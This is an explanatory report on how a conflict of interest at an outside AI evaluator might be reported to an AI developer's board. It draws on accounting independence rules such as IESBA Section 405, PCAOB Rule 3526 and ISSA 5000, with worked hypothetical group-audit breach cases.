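# Reporting an Outside Evaluator's Conflict of Interest to the Board of an AI Developer

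## What does it mean for an outside evaluator to lose its independence, and who needs to know?

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI developer's models or reviews its safety practices without belonging to the developer. Before releasing a model, for example, a developer might ask an evaluator whether the model could help an amateur break into a company's network, and later cite the answer to customers and regulators. Some evaluators have ties to the developers they test, such as fees, shares or former colleagues. When such a tie comes to light, someone has to decide whether the test results still count, and the managers who hired the evaluator may not be the right people to do so. Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for much longer, and they have terms for it and a written procedure for telling the client's board.

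In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute listed checking companies' claims among the main benefits of outside testing. It said an outside tester's legitimacy comes from being independent and free of conflicts of interest. The Institute also thought the science was too young for a tester to certify any system as safe. That makes independence more important, because readers of the results rely heavily on the tester's judgement when the methods are unsettled.

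### The claimant, the checker and the reader

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) uses "assurance" for work that raises someone's confidence in a claim. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) and its accompanying framework describe assurance as involving at least three parties. A responsible party answers for the thing under examination and usually makes the claim about it, a practitioner checks the claim, and intended users rely on the check. The responsible party may be one of the users but not the only one, because assurance is meant to raise somebody else's confidence. ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, notes that the responsible party, the users or both may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in every case.

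In AI, the developer is the responsible party. It might claim, for example, that its new model gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen. The evaluator tests the claim, and customers, insurers, governments and the public rely on the result, as does the developer's own board. The IAASB allows the responsible party and the user to be in the same company, and gives the example of a supervisory board that seeks assurance about information from the executive board it oversees.

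The words "audit" and "assurance" have no fixed meaning in AI. For accountants, an audit of financial statements is one kind of assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" for retrospective checks on outcomes, which tend to be punitive, and "assurance" for work throughout a system's life that aims to improve it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an audit when outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. All of them want a third party essentially because a company has an interest in the verdict on its own product.

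A tie between a developer and its evaluator makes the evaluation less informative even if nobody cheats. In an invented example, one model in five has a dangerous flaw, and an evaluator without ties passes 95 per cent of sound models and 10 per cent of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 models it passes 760 sound ones and 20 flawed ones, so a model that passes has a 2.6 per cent chance of being flawed (20 in 780). Now suppose the evaluator has a stake in the developer, and a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this has softened its standard enough for it to pass 40 per cent of flawed models. On average, the reader should expect it to pass 25 per cent of them, or 50 models, which raises the chance that a passed model is flawed to 6.2 per cent (50 in 810). The evaluator may in fact have been as strict as ever, but the reader has no way to tell.

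The stake can also bias an honest tester. Testers choose how hard to push a model: which prompts to try, whether to train it further on the task, and what software tools to give it. The AI Security Institute calls it an open question how fully any evaluation draws out a model's capabilities. In the pilot scheme it describes, automated tests take a few days, and concerning or surprising results lead to slower work by experts, which takes several weeks at its most thorough. A tester who would rather not upset a client can judge a borderline result unsurprising, stop after the automated tests, and sincerely believe that no further testing was needed.

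### Independence of mind and in appearance

Accountants therefore ask for two kinds of independence, defined by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose code the professional body ACCA reprints in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). Independence of mind is a state of mind that lets a person reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the assessor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. In practice, people mostly argue about appearance because nobody can inspect a state of mind.

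The outsider in the code's definition is an imaginary person who weighs all the relevant facts that the assessor knew, or could reasonably have known, at the time. This person need not be an accountant but has enough knowledge and experience to judge the matter impartially. The informed third party test, as this is called, is stricter than asking whether the assessor feels unbiased, but more lenient than asking whether a hostile newspaper could make the tie look bad. In AI, the outsider would have to understand how model testing works, and in particular how much discretion it allows.

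IESBA sorts the things that can endanger independence into five threats. The AI examples here are all invented.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the assessor's judgement. (Invented: an evaluator earns half its income from one developer and hopes to renew the contract.)
- Self-review: the assessor fails to judge properly some earlier work, its own or a colleague's, on which it now relies. (Invented: an evaluator that designed a developer's misuse filter in spring tests in autumn whether the filter holds.)
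- Advocacy: the assessor promotes the client's position so far that its objectivity suffers. (Invented: an evaluator's director lobbies legislators on the developer's behalf while her staff test its model.)
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. (Invented: two testers who have spent three years in the developer's office take its logs on trust.)
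- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively. (Invented: a manager hints that a harsh report would cost the evaluator its early access to the next model.)

One circumstance can create several threats to independence at once. For example, an evaluator who used to work for the developer, still holds its shares and now tests a system he helped to build faces at least the self-interest, self-review and familiarity threats.

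*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that AI developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the developer's permission to do its work. Brundage and colleagues argue that a fee that does not depend on the result is only a partial remedy, because the assessor may still believe that the result will affect future work or continued access. A charity with no commercial income can therefore face self-interest and intimidation threats much as a firm does.

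### Threat, managed conflict and breach

An assessor may still be allowed to do the work despite a threat to its independence. Under the IESBA code, it must judge whether the threat is at an acceptable level, meaning that the assessor would probably pass the informed third party test. If the threat exceeds that level, the assessor must remove the circumstance that creates it, apply safeguards that reduce it, or turn down or end the work. Some threats can be addressed only by turning down or ending the work.

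Suppose a tester owns shares in the developer whose model her team is about to examine. The shares create a self-interest threat from the day she joins the work, whatever her intentions. If she tells her employer, sells the shares before testing starts, and the evaluator mentions this in its report, the parties have disclosed and managed the conflict. If the contract bars testers from holding such shares and she keeps them throughout the test, the evaluator has committed a breach, even if a second team repeats the work and gets identical results. In the code that ACCA reprints, calling a firm "independent" means that it has complied with the independence rules, so a finding of breach requires no proof of bias.

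Disclosing a conflict of interest is different from managing it. If a tester discloses that she owns shares in the developer but keeps them, readers can discount her results, but she still has the same incentive.

A breach also requires a rule, so an evaluator with no independence clause in its contract and no professional code to follow could have a serious conflict without breaching anything. Accountants have partly closed this gap by making it a rule to identify and address threats. IESBA intends this duty to deter them from assuming that whatever the code does not prohibit is allowed, an assumption that an AI evaluator without an equivalent duty is free to make.

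*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluators who work inside a developer should, at a minimum, keep full editorial control, disclose and manage relevant conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties and any reward that depends on the outcome. It also says that excluding everyone with past connections to a leading developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. If that is right, managed conflicts will be common in AI evaluation for some time, and it will matter a great deal who judges whether they are managed well enough.

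### Why the board, and not only management

Auditing standards use the phrase "those charged with governance" for the people who oversee an organisation's strategic direction and its accountability. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 260 (Revised November 2019)* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, includes a company's executive and non-executive directors in this group, along with the members of its audit committee if it has one. Management means the people with executive responsibility for running the organisation's operations. At an AI developer, management would include the executives who approve a release and the staff who choose evaluators and negotiate their contracts.

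The board and management should be treated as separate audiences because management made the claim being tested and often chose the evaluator, while the board relies on the result. If only management learns of a conflict, the party under examination decides whether the examination was fair, and the board keeps relying on the report without knowing its weakness. This can go wrong even when managers are honest, because they have a launch date and a favourable report, and the tie may look minor to people who know and like the evaluator.

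According to the Financial Reporting Council, an auditor must tell the board the things that the standard requires, even if management has already done so. Management has its own duty to raise governance matters with the board, but a message from management can affect only the form or timing of the auditor's own message.

The two groups can overlap. An executive director belongs to both, and in a small firm a single owner may be the only member of either. Under the standard, the auditor must decide who the right recipient is and, if it tells only a committee, consider whether to tell the full board as well. Where everyone on the board also manages the company, the auditor need not repeat the message to the same people, though it must be satisfied that everyone who should know does know. A developer's chief executive may well sit on its board, but a message to the chief executive alone reaches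 management and only one director, so it is not a report to the board.

### Three arrangements

How easily such a report gets made depends on who hired the conflicted assessor and who relies on its work first. Three arrangements matter when comparing auditing with AI evaluation.

| Arrangement | Who may have the conflict | Who relies on its work first | Who relies on the result after that |
|---|---|---|---|
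| Group audit | A component auditor, which audits one part of a group of companies | The lead auditor, which signs the opinion on the whole group | The client's board, shareholders and lenders |
| Subcontracted test | A specialist lab, which runs some of the tests | The lead assessor, which answers for the whole assessment | The developer's board and management, then outside readers |
| Direct hire | The evaluator | The developer's management, which decides on release | The developer's board, customers, governments and the public |

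In a group audit, the lead auditor signs the opinion. Under the IAASB framework, the practitioner who expresses a conclusion is solely responsible for it, even when using another practitioner's work. The lead auditor must also be involved enough in the other firm's work to judge whether it is adequate. If a component auditor in another country turns out to own part of the client, the lead auditor therefore has a reason to act on the conflict, and it is outside the client's management. Auditing rules rely on both facts when they require the lead auditor to tell the client's board.

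Subcontracting a test creates nearly the same situation. A lead assessor reviewing a developer might, for example, send the biological weapons tests to a specialist lab. Brundage and colleagues recommend this when no single organisation has all the expertise needed, with the lead responsible for the whole audit's scope, assessments, conclusions and reporting. They expect such arrangements to be commonly needed in the near to medium term.

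Their proposal would also tend to concentrate conflicts of interest among subcontractors. They want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the developer, but would let others on the audit hold shares if they disclose them. They also suggest that recent employees of AI developers could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task where a long waiting period would be too restrictive. There are sensible reasons for this in a field with few experts, but a lead auditor should expect to find ties among its subcontractors. They acknowledge that a lead could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, in which case the lead's independence would protect very little.

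AI developers today commonly hire their outside evaluators directly. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or commissions and pays for them, and that the developer controls the terms either way. Brundage and colleagues describe individually negotiated contracts under strict confidentiality, and say that developers have substantial influence over the work's timing, scope and publication. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with access much like an employee's. That access changes how much an evaluator can see, but it does not by itself put another firm between the evaluator and the developer.

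Some outside evaluations may fall short of assurance as accountants define it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) makes the practitioner responsible for deciding which procedures to carry out, when, and how extensively. It separates assurance from engagements in which the practitioner carries out an agreed list of procedures and reports the facts without a conclusion. An evaluator that runs the tests a developer chose, in the week the developer allowed, seems to be doing something closer to the second kind of work.

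When an AI developer hires an evaluator directly, there is no lead auditor whose reputation depends on the evaluator's work, so no outside firm has its own reason to look for a conflict of interest and report it to the board. Those best placed to know about a conflict are the evaluator, which would have to report itself, and the managers who hired it, whose claim it was testing.

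## What must an auditor do when a subcontracted firm loses its independence?

A component auditor that breaches independence requirements must report the breach to the lead auditor, which must then report it to the client's board. IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Relating to the Definition of Engagement Team* (2023) sets out the steps in a new Section 405 of the ethics code. These steps apply to group audits of financial periods that began on or after 15 December 2023, though the United States has its own independence rules.

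The component auditor first ends the tie and writes to the lead partner, who is responsible for the whole group audit at the lead auditor. The lead partner then decides whether the component auditor's work is still usable. Even if the lead partner thinks it is, the lead auditor may use the work only if the client's board agrees.

### A firm that audits its own bookkeeping

In a hypothetical case, a listed manufacturer owns a small, unlisted subsidiary abroad. The lead auditor asks a local firm to audit the subsidiary's 2025 accounts for the group audit. The local firm is outside the lead auditor's network, meaning the two firms do not cooperate under common ownership, a common brand, shared profits or similar ties. On 3 March 2025 the subsidiary's bookkeeper resigns, and the local firm's outsourcing department takes over the bookkeeping. The local firm will now audit invoices that its own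 staff recorded, which creates a self-review threat.

The contract also breaks a specific ban. In the code that ACCA reprints, a listed company is a "public interest entity", and its auditors face stricter rules. If the group is such an entity, an out-of-network component auditor may not keep the books of the subsidiary it audits, even if the subsidiary is unlisted. Some commenters on the draft thought this excessive for small subsidiaries. IESBA kept the rule, reasoning that all the audit work supports an opinion on the group's accounts and should therefore follow the group's rules. It also cited ISA 600 (Revised), the auditing standard for group audits, which does not distinguish between subsidiaries by size once the lead auditor has decided that they need audit work.

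The local firm has more freedom in its dealings with the parent company. The code bars it from owning shares in the parent and restricts loans between them, but does not ban it outright from keeping the parent's books. The firm has to consider such work only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the work affects its independence from the subsidiary. IESBA reasoned that the greatest threat arises where a firm does its audit work, and that applying every rule across the group could leave too few firms willing to act as component auditors.

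Two exceptions might have permitted the bookkeeping contract, but neither applies. Under the transitional rule in IESBA's final text, a component auditor may complete a service that it agreed to and began before 15 December 2023, but this contract started in 2025. A component auditor may also prepare a subsidiary's statutory accounts on certain conditions. According to an October 2023 Q&A by IESBA staff, one condition is that the firm has not prepared the underlying accounting records, but the local firm has prepared them.

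Cancelling the contract will not undo the breach either. The component auditor must be independent from the start of the period the accounts cover until the lead auditor issues the group audit report. The staff give the example of a firm that only counts a client's inventory. It must stay independent after the count because the lead auditor may ask it for more evidence.

### The component auditor's report

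ISA 600 requires the lead partner to ask each component auditor whether it has complied with the independence rules. On 12 January 2026, while preparing its answer, the local firm comes across the bookkeeping contract. Section 405 now requires it to do four things:

1. end, suspend or eliminate the tie, and deal with the consequences of the breach;
2. evaluate how significant the breach is, and how it affects the firm's objectivity and its ability to do the audit work;
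3. determine whether any available action would deal with the consequences satisfactorily;
4. promptly write to the lead partner with its assessment and the action it has taken or proposes.

The firm cancels the contract on 13 January and spends two days on its assessment. The factors in the code that ACCA reprints include the breach's nature and duration, any earlier breaches on the same audit, whether anyone on the audit team knew of the tie, and the effect of any service on the accounting records. The local firm can say that its audit team did not know of the tie and that this is its first breach. But the contract ran for more than ten months, and the work done under it produced the records being audited.

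The remedy has to fit the threat to independence. If a junior auditor had owned shares in the subsidiary, the local firm might remove him and have a colleague repeat his work. But here the firm kept the subsidiary's books, so new auditors from the same firm would still be checking the firm's own work. For services that affect the accounting records, the code gives the example of having another firm repeat enough of the service to take responsibility for it. The local firm proposes that a second firm redo the bookkeeping and take responsibility for it before the local firm's auditors audit the books.

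The local firm sends its letter to the lead partner on 15 January. IESBA usually leaves the form of such messages open, and considered doing so here. It decided to require a written message because later discussions and reviews, both within the lead auditor's firm and with the client's board, would build on it. A written assessment also makes it harder for the component auditor to change its account later, although IESBA did not give that as a reason.

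Some commenters warned that the law in certain countries might forbid a component auditor to tell a foreign lead auditor about a breach. IESBA expected little difficulty in practice, because ISA 600 requires the lead partner to evaluate at the planning stage whether the lead auditor can be sufficiently involved in the component auditor's work, taking into account any restrictions on communication. But a lead auditor that misses such a restriction during planning may never be told about a breach.

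According to IESBA staff, a lead partner who is the first to notice a problem must tell the component auditor, which then determines whether a breach has occurred and, if so, starts on the four steps. Meanwhile, a separate auditing standard, ISA 220 (Revised), requires the lead partner to evaluate any threat to independence and take appropriate action. But the component auditor still makes the formal finding, even though it has the most to lose if a breach is found.

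### The lead partner's decision

The lead partner must review the local firm's assessment, evaluate whether the lead auditor can use the local firm's work, and determine whether anything more needs doing. IESBA chose the word "review" deliberately. One commenter had argued that the partner should not have to assess the component auditor's objectivity, and IESBA agreed that a lead partner cannot do so. With the information available, the partner can only review the component auditor's own assessment. (The staff's later questions and answers use the word "assess", but only the code's text is authoritative.)

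The partner must still apply the informed third party test to the component auditor, and if the firm fails it, the lead auditor cannot use its work. If the test concerns appearance, this requirement is compatible with IESBA's view that the partner cannot evaluate the component auditor's objectivity. The partner cannot know whether the local firm's auditors would have been lenient about their colleagues' entries, but can judge how an outsider who knew the facts would see the arrangement.

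In the bookkeeping case, an outsider who knew only that the firm had kept the books for ten months and then audited them would probably consider its objectivity compromised. The outsider might think differently if another firm had redone the books. On 20 January the lead partner decides that the proposed remedy is nearly enough. Some of the local firm's audit work dates from November, when its auditors were still examining their colleagues' entries, so the lead auditor will itself test the subsidiary's purchases and debts to suppliers. Section 405 allows the lead auditor to carry out specific procedures on the affected areas or ask the component auditor for further remedial work.

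Another partner could reasonably reject the local firm's work altogether. The code sets no threshold, such as a number of months or a share of the group's revenue, and IESBA declined to give examples of when a lead partner should ask for more, because the answer depends on the facts. ISA 600 limits this discretion by barring the lead auditor from using a component auditor's work if that firm has committed a breach that hasn't been dealt with satisfactorily. The lead auditor must then do the work itself, ask another component auditor to do it, or find the evidence in some other way.

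Several commenters, including a member of the Monitoring Group, a body of international regulators, thought it might be inappropriate to let a firm in breach repair its own work. IESBA replied that the code already allowed any firm in breach to take remedial action, and that the lead partner would review whatever a component auditor did or proposed. It also added a reference to the code's list of example remedies to guide component auditors.

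The first part of this reply shows that the rule is consistent with the rest of the code, but not that it is safe. The lead partner's review is a better answer, but much of what the partner reviews comes from the firm in breach. The strength of the objection seems to depend on the remedy. It is weak when another firm redoes the work, as with the subsidiary's books. It is much stronger when the component auditor rechecks its own judgements, for example on whether customers will pay their debts, because the motive that may have biased the first attempt could bias the second.

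### The board's agreement or refusal

On 21 January the lead partner discusses the breach with the listed parent's audit committee, because the discussion has to be with the group's governance body. Telling the subsidiary's directors would not be enough, and they may well have approved the bookkeeping contract themselves.

Section 405 requires the discussion to cover the component auditor's assessment of the breach, including its nature and duration, and the action the firm has taken or could take. The lead auditor must also say whether this action deals with the consequences satisfactorily or whether the lead auditor will get its evidence by other means. The discussion must happen as soon as possible, unless the board has set a different timetable for less significant breaches, such as hearing about them once a quarter.

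The lead auditor confirms all this in a letter on 23 January. The lead auditor must put everything it discussed in writing and obtain the committee's concurrence that the action can deal with the breach satisfactorily, or has already done so. An unanswered letter therefore does not meet the requirement. The code prescribes no form for the letter, but IESBA staff say it should give the board enough information, early enough, to judge both the remedy and whether the lead auditor can use the work.

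The lead partner and the board must both agree before the component auditor's work can be used. The committee may reject work that the partner would accept, but it cannot make the partner use work that fails the informed third party test, however inconvenient the delay.

Suppose the committee concurs on 28 January. The second firm finishes redoing the books in mid-February and finds a few invoices recorded in the wrong month. The local firm audits the corrected books, the lead auditor tests purchases and supplier debts, and the group audit report comes out on 12 March as planned.

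Now suppose the committee refuses. Its members think a firm that overlooked its own contract for ten months should not audit the subsidiary at all, no matter who redoes the books. Section 405 does not require them to give reasons, and the lead partner's favourable view no longer matters. The lead auditor may not use the work the local firm did for the group audit.

The refusal extends beyond the areas the bookkeeping affected, so the lead auditor also loses the evidence from the subsidiary's stock count on 31 December, which the local firm's auditors attended. The lead auditor hires a different local firm, which counts the stock in February and uses deliveries and sales since the year-end to work out how much there was on 31 December. Since the original firm recorded many of those deliveries and sales, the new auditors have to check them against suppliers' and customers' documents. The group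 audit report comes out on 16 April, five weeks late.

The committee's decision applies only to the group audit. The local firm may also audit the subsidiary's own statutory accounts, which is a separate engagement and can come under different independence rules. If those rules allow it, the firm could lose its part in the group audit and still sign the subsidiary's accounts.

A board hears less about ties that fall short of a breach. ISA 260, the international standard on communicating with those charged with governance, requires the auditor of a listed company to state in writing that its team, the firm and any network firms have complied with the independence rules. The auditor must also report any relationships of the firm and its network that people might reasonably think affect its independence, along with any safeguards. Section 405 instead requires a component auditor outside the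 network to tell the lead partner about any independence question that required significant judgement, and to explain why it considers the threat acceptable. Section 405 does not require the lead partner to tell the board, so the board may never learn of a conflict that the firms consider well managed.

### When the firm belongs to the lead auditor's network

If the local firm had belonged to the lead auditor's network, the same bookkeeping contract could have ended the whole audit. Every firm in a network must be independent of the other firms' audit clients, so a breach by one is in effect a breach by the lead auditor too, as IESBA explained. The local firm would still go through its four steps and the lead partner would still review its assessment, but the lead auditor would also have to follow the code's general procedure for its own breaches (paragraphs R400.80 to R400.89).

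Under that procedure, the lead auditor evaluates whether it is still objective and can still issue an audit report. It must comply with any legal requirements that the breach triggers, and consider reporting the breach to a regulator where that is expected or common practice. If no action can satisfactorily address the breach, it must tell the board as soon as possible and take steps to end the audit. If the law forbids it to resign, it must instead meet any reporting or disclosure duties that apply.

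| | Firm outside the lead auditor's network | Firm inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Whose objectivity is in doubt | The component auditor's | The component auditor's and the lead auditor's |
| What the board learns | The component auditor's assessment, the remedy, and whether the lead auditor will use other evidence | The breach and its remedy, how it happened and came to light, why the lead auditor considers itself still objective, and its policies for preventing breaches |
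| What follows if the board refuses to concur | The lead auditor may not use the component auditor's work | The lead auditor must take steps to end the audit |
| Audit reports from earlier years | Section 405 contains no step for these | The lead auditor considers whether the breach affects them and whether to withdraw them, and discusses this with the board |

The board hears about the lead auditor's policies only in the second case because that is the only case in which those policies help the board judge the lead auditor's own independence. An outside firm has its own quality controls, which the lead auditor does not run. IESBA also acknowledged that the lead auditor has no practical way to monitor and discipline an outside firm.

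The first draft applied the component auditor's four steps only to firms outside the network. Several regulators objected that this made the process for network firms look less strict, so IESBA applied the steps to every component auditor. The rules still give boards less power over network firms. A board can exclude an outside firm it distrusts with some delay, but if it rejects a network firm's remedy, it risks losing its lead auditor, possibly weeks before the accounts are due. That could make boards more reluctant to reject a network firm's remedy, although the threat to independence is at least as serious.

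### Outside experts and further subcontractors

This procedure does not cover external experts, who are people or organisations with skills outside accounting and auditing whose work helps the auditor obtain evidence. A land valuer is an external expert, and a specialist in testing AI models would be too. In the final text, IESBA excludes external experts from both the engagement team and the wider audit team, so the independence standards do not apply to them. However, a tax accountant who carries out audit procedures belongs to the team, because tax accounting counts as accounting expertise.

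The exclusion follows the approach of the auditing standards. Auditors cannot direct and supervise an expert in another field as closely as they can their own staff. ISA 620 instead requires them to evaluate the expert's objectivity, which includes asking about interests and relationships that might threaten it. Suppose a valuer prices the subsidiary's land while her firm owns shares in the parent. The auditor should discover this and may decide to discard the valuation. But the valuer has breached no rule in Section 405, so that section does not require a letter to the lead partner, a discussion with the board or concurrence.

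IESBA has since added Section 390, on using the work of an external expert, to the 2025 edition of its code, which ACCA reprints. The section takes effect for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies with a calendar financial year it will first apply to the 2027 accounts. IESBA encourages firms to adopt it earlier. Section 390 belongs to the code's general ethics rules for accountants in practice, not to the independence standards that contain Section 405, so an expert's conflict still does not trigger the breach procedure for component auditors.

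Section 405 also requires less of firms further down the chain of subcontractors. For example, the local firm might ask a sister firm in its network to attend the stock count. IESBA staff consider the individuals who do the counting to be members of the group audit team, so they must be independent of the subsidiary, the listed parent, and any company through which the parent controls the subsidiary. But the sister firm reports to the local firm, not to the lead auditor, so it does not count as a component auditor and the independence rules for component auditors do not apply to it. The local firm bears sole responsibility for the work.

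If the sister firm had kept the subsidiary's books, the local firm would have to evaluate and address the threat only if it knew of the contract or had reason to believe one existed. Some commenters wanted component auditors to make inquiries within their own networks. IESBA declined to require these inquiries because it thought the administrative burden was out of proportion to the threats they would probably uncover. A local firm that has no reason to suspect its sister firm, and does not ask, will have nothing to report to the lead partner.

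## Do other fields require the same report?

Of four comparable regimes, only sustainability assurance uses the same procedure, which it adapted from the accountants' code. US auditors must tell a client's audit committee about ties that might affect their independence, but the committee's agreement has less effect. Certification bodies, testing laboratories and the auditors of large online platforms must avoid conflicts of interest and take responsibility for their subcontractors, but their rules don't require them to report a subcontractor's breach to the client's board.

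### United States audits

Before 2002, the managers of a US company often chose its auditor and negotiated the fee, much as managers at AI developers now hire evaluators. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal audit work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and in July 2002 a US Senate subcommittee found that its board had failed to ensure Andersen's independence by letting the firm do internal audit work and consulting alongside the audit. A report to the board about these services would have added little, since the board had allowed them.

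Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same month. Its Section 301 added Section 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act, which makes a listed company's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. The auditor reports directly to the committee, whose members must be directors and may not take consulting fees from the company. Sarbanes-Oxley also bans auditors from selling certain services, including bookkeeping, to their audit clients and requires the committee to approve most other services in advance. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

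PCAOB Rule 3526 requires an audit firm to disclose its ties in writing to a prospective client's audit committee before it accepts the client, as WilmerHale's *SEC Approves Revised Rule for Auditor Communications to Audit Committees About Independence* (2008) explains. At least once a year after that, the firm must describe any relationships that people might reasonably think affect its independence, including relationships that break no rule. It must also discuss them with the committee, confirm in writing that it is independent, and keep a record of the discussion.

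Rule 3526 covers the auditor and its affiliates. For other firms that take part in the audit, the PCAOB's planning standard, AS 2101, requires the lead auditor to obtain a written description of each firm's ties to the client and a written statement of whether the firm complies with the independence rules. Paragraph .10 of AS 1301 requires the lead auditor to tell the committee these firms' names, locations and planned responsibilities. Lead auditors sometimes get the names wrong. SEC staff's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* describes lead auditors who were careless about which legal entity did the work. A committee given the wrong name could ask about the wrong firm's ties.

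Suppose the manufacturer whose subsidiary had its books kept by a local audit firm were listed in New York. Its audit committee would know that the local firm was taking part in the audit, and the local firm would have to disclose the bookkeeping contract to the lead auditor. But PCAOB rules don't require the lead auditor to get the committee's agreement before using the local firm's work. The committee could exclude the local firm by replacing the lead auditor, but that would be drastic.

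The PCAOB has no jurisdiction over audit committees, as FM magazine's *New US auditing standard deems effective communication “integral”* points out, so its standards bind only auditors. This doesn't fully explain why they give the committee no veto, because IESBA has no authority over boards either. Section 405 of its code still gives the board a veto, by forbidding the lead auditor to use the work unless the board agrees.

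### Whether a US audit committee can cure a breach

An audit committee's agreement doesn't cure a breach of the SEC's independence rules. Under the general standard in Rule 2-01(b), the SEC will not recognise an auditor as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. This resembles the informed third party test. The rules also contain specific prohibitions, which an auditor can violate while believing itself objective.

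PCAOB staff issued guidance for such auditors in 2019. *PCAOB staff guidance on audit committee communications regarding independence violations* (2019), a summary on the law firm blog Cooley PubCo, reports that the staff had noticed some firms breaking an independence rule and still confirming that they were independent. Some firms told the audit committee as soon as they discovered the violation, while others waited for the annual Rule 3526 communication.

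Under the guidance, the firm must describe each violation and explain why it did not impair the firm's objectivity. If there were several violations, the firm must also explain why they do not impair its objectivity when taken together. The firm then discusses its analysis with the committee and confirms in writing that it would be independent except for the violations it has identified. The committee must make its own assessment and should pay particular attention to how a reasonable investor would see the matter.

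If the firm and the committee both conclude that the firm remains objective, they may decide to continue the audit. But the firm has still violated the rule, and the SEC could treat the company's filing as deficient. The company or the firm can consult SEC staff, who have sometimes not objected to a firm staying on. Cooley PubCo's *OCA updates auditor independence FAQs* (2019) warns that, in a worse case, the firm may have to withdraw its report and the company may need another firm to repeat the audit.

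A US committee that agrees to continue therefore risks a decision the regulator may later disagree with. Under Section 405, the board's concurrence settles the matter once the lead partner has accepted the work. The US arrangement gives a committee more reason to be strict, but a committee that wants a clear answer has to ask the SEC.

Shareholders may learn nothing about the violation, because the guidance lets the auditor keep the usual title, "Report of Independent Registered Public Accounting Firm", on its public report. PCAOB staff reasoned that the title does not specifically assert compliance, and that the phrase "is required to be independent" in the report describes a legal duty. In a letter misdated November 2018, the Consumer Federation of America and four other groups told the SEC's chairman that the guidance would deceive investors, and asked him to have it withdrawn. The staff's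 reading is defensible, but few shareholders would guess that a firm could call itself independent in the title after telling the audit committee about a violation.

### Finding breaches inside the audit firm

A firm can report only the breaches it knows about, so the PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, requires firms to have policies for finding them. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than first planned. The PCAOB amended it on 9 September (PCAOB, 2026), and the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November without changing the effective date (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

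Paragraph .33 of the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* requires staff to report independence violations they become aware of that may affect the firm. The same applies to outsiders who work on the firm's behalf and are subject to the independence rules. The firm must keep a list of clients and related companies in which its people may not hold certain interests, and must send out any additions at least monthly. Firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and other issuers must use an automated system to identify investments that might impair independence.

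QC 1000 has a weaker requirement to tell the client. The firm's policies must cover communicating violations to outside parties such as audit committees "as appropriate", which gives the firm considerable discretion over when to report one. The September amendments also removed a requirement that the largest firms have someone without ties to the firm review their main judgements about their own quality controls. The PCAOB's list of amendments includes no change to the independence provisions.

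### Sustainability assurance

Many companies publish figures such as greenhouse gas emissions and workplace injuries, and hire outside firms to check them. The IAASB's standard for this work, ISSA 5000 (2024), applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. IESBA issued matching ethics standards in 2025, most of which apply from the same date. It wrote them for all practitioners, because engineering firms and certification bodies also do this work.

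Section 5405 of these ethics standards adapts the breach procedure from Section 405. If a consultancy that checks emissions at a client's foreign plant also designed the plant's system for measuring them, the consultancy and the lead practitioner would have to follow much the same steps as a component auditor and a lead auditor, including getting the client's board to concur.

The lead practitioner may also want to rely on work it did not direct, such as an emissions check that a supplier commissioned for its own report. ISSA 5000 requires the practitioner to follow the ethical rules on using such work, consider the other firm's competence, and decide whether the work is adequate for the new purpose. Conflicts are harder to handle here because neither the lead practitioner nor its client hired the other firm. IESBA has postponed its independence rules for work at suppliers and other businesses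 in a company's value chain until periods beginning on or after 1 July 2028.

Separate rules cover outside experts, such as a specialist in measuring methane leaks. The lead practitioner must assess whether the expert is objective and may not use the expert's work if they are not. That decision does not depend on the board's agreement.

IESBA's new standards are the best evidence that the reporting procedure can be written for assessors who are not accountants. They don't yet show how well the procedure works, because few practitioners can have used it before its start date.

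### Certification and testing

A certification body audits an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and controls, and issues a certificate if the system meets a given standard. Clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), the international standard for these bodies, requires them to keep identifying threats to their impartiality and to show how they remove or reduce those threats. Their staff and outside auditors must disclose any conflict they know of, and the body may not use anyone who cannot show that they have no conflict.

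These disclosures go to the certification body, whose senior management decides whether any remaining risk is acceptable. The body must consult interested parties about its impartiality, but it does not need the agreement of the client's board.

Under clause 7.5, a certification body may subcontract audits, but not the decision to grant a certificate. It must cover conflicts of interest in its contract with the subcontractor, and it remains responsible for the work. Clause 5.2 forbids it to subcontract an audit to a firm that sells consultancy on management systems. Under clause 9.2.3, it must name the audit team early enough for the client to object. It must change the team if the objection is valid, but this helps only if the client knows about the conflict before the audit starts.

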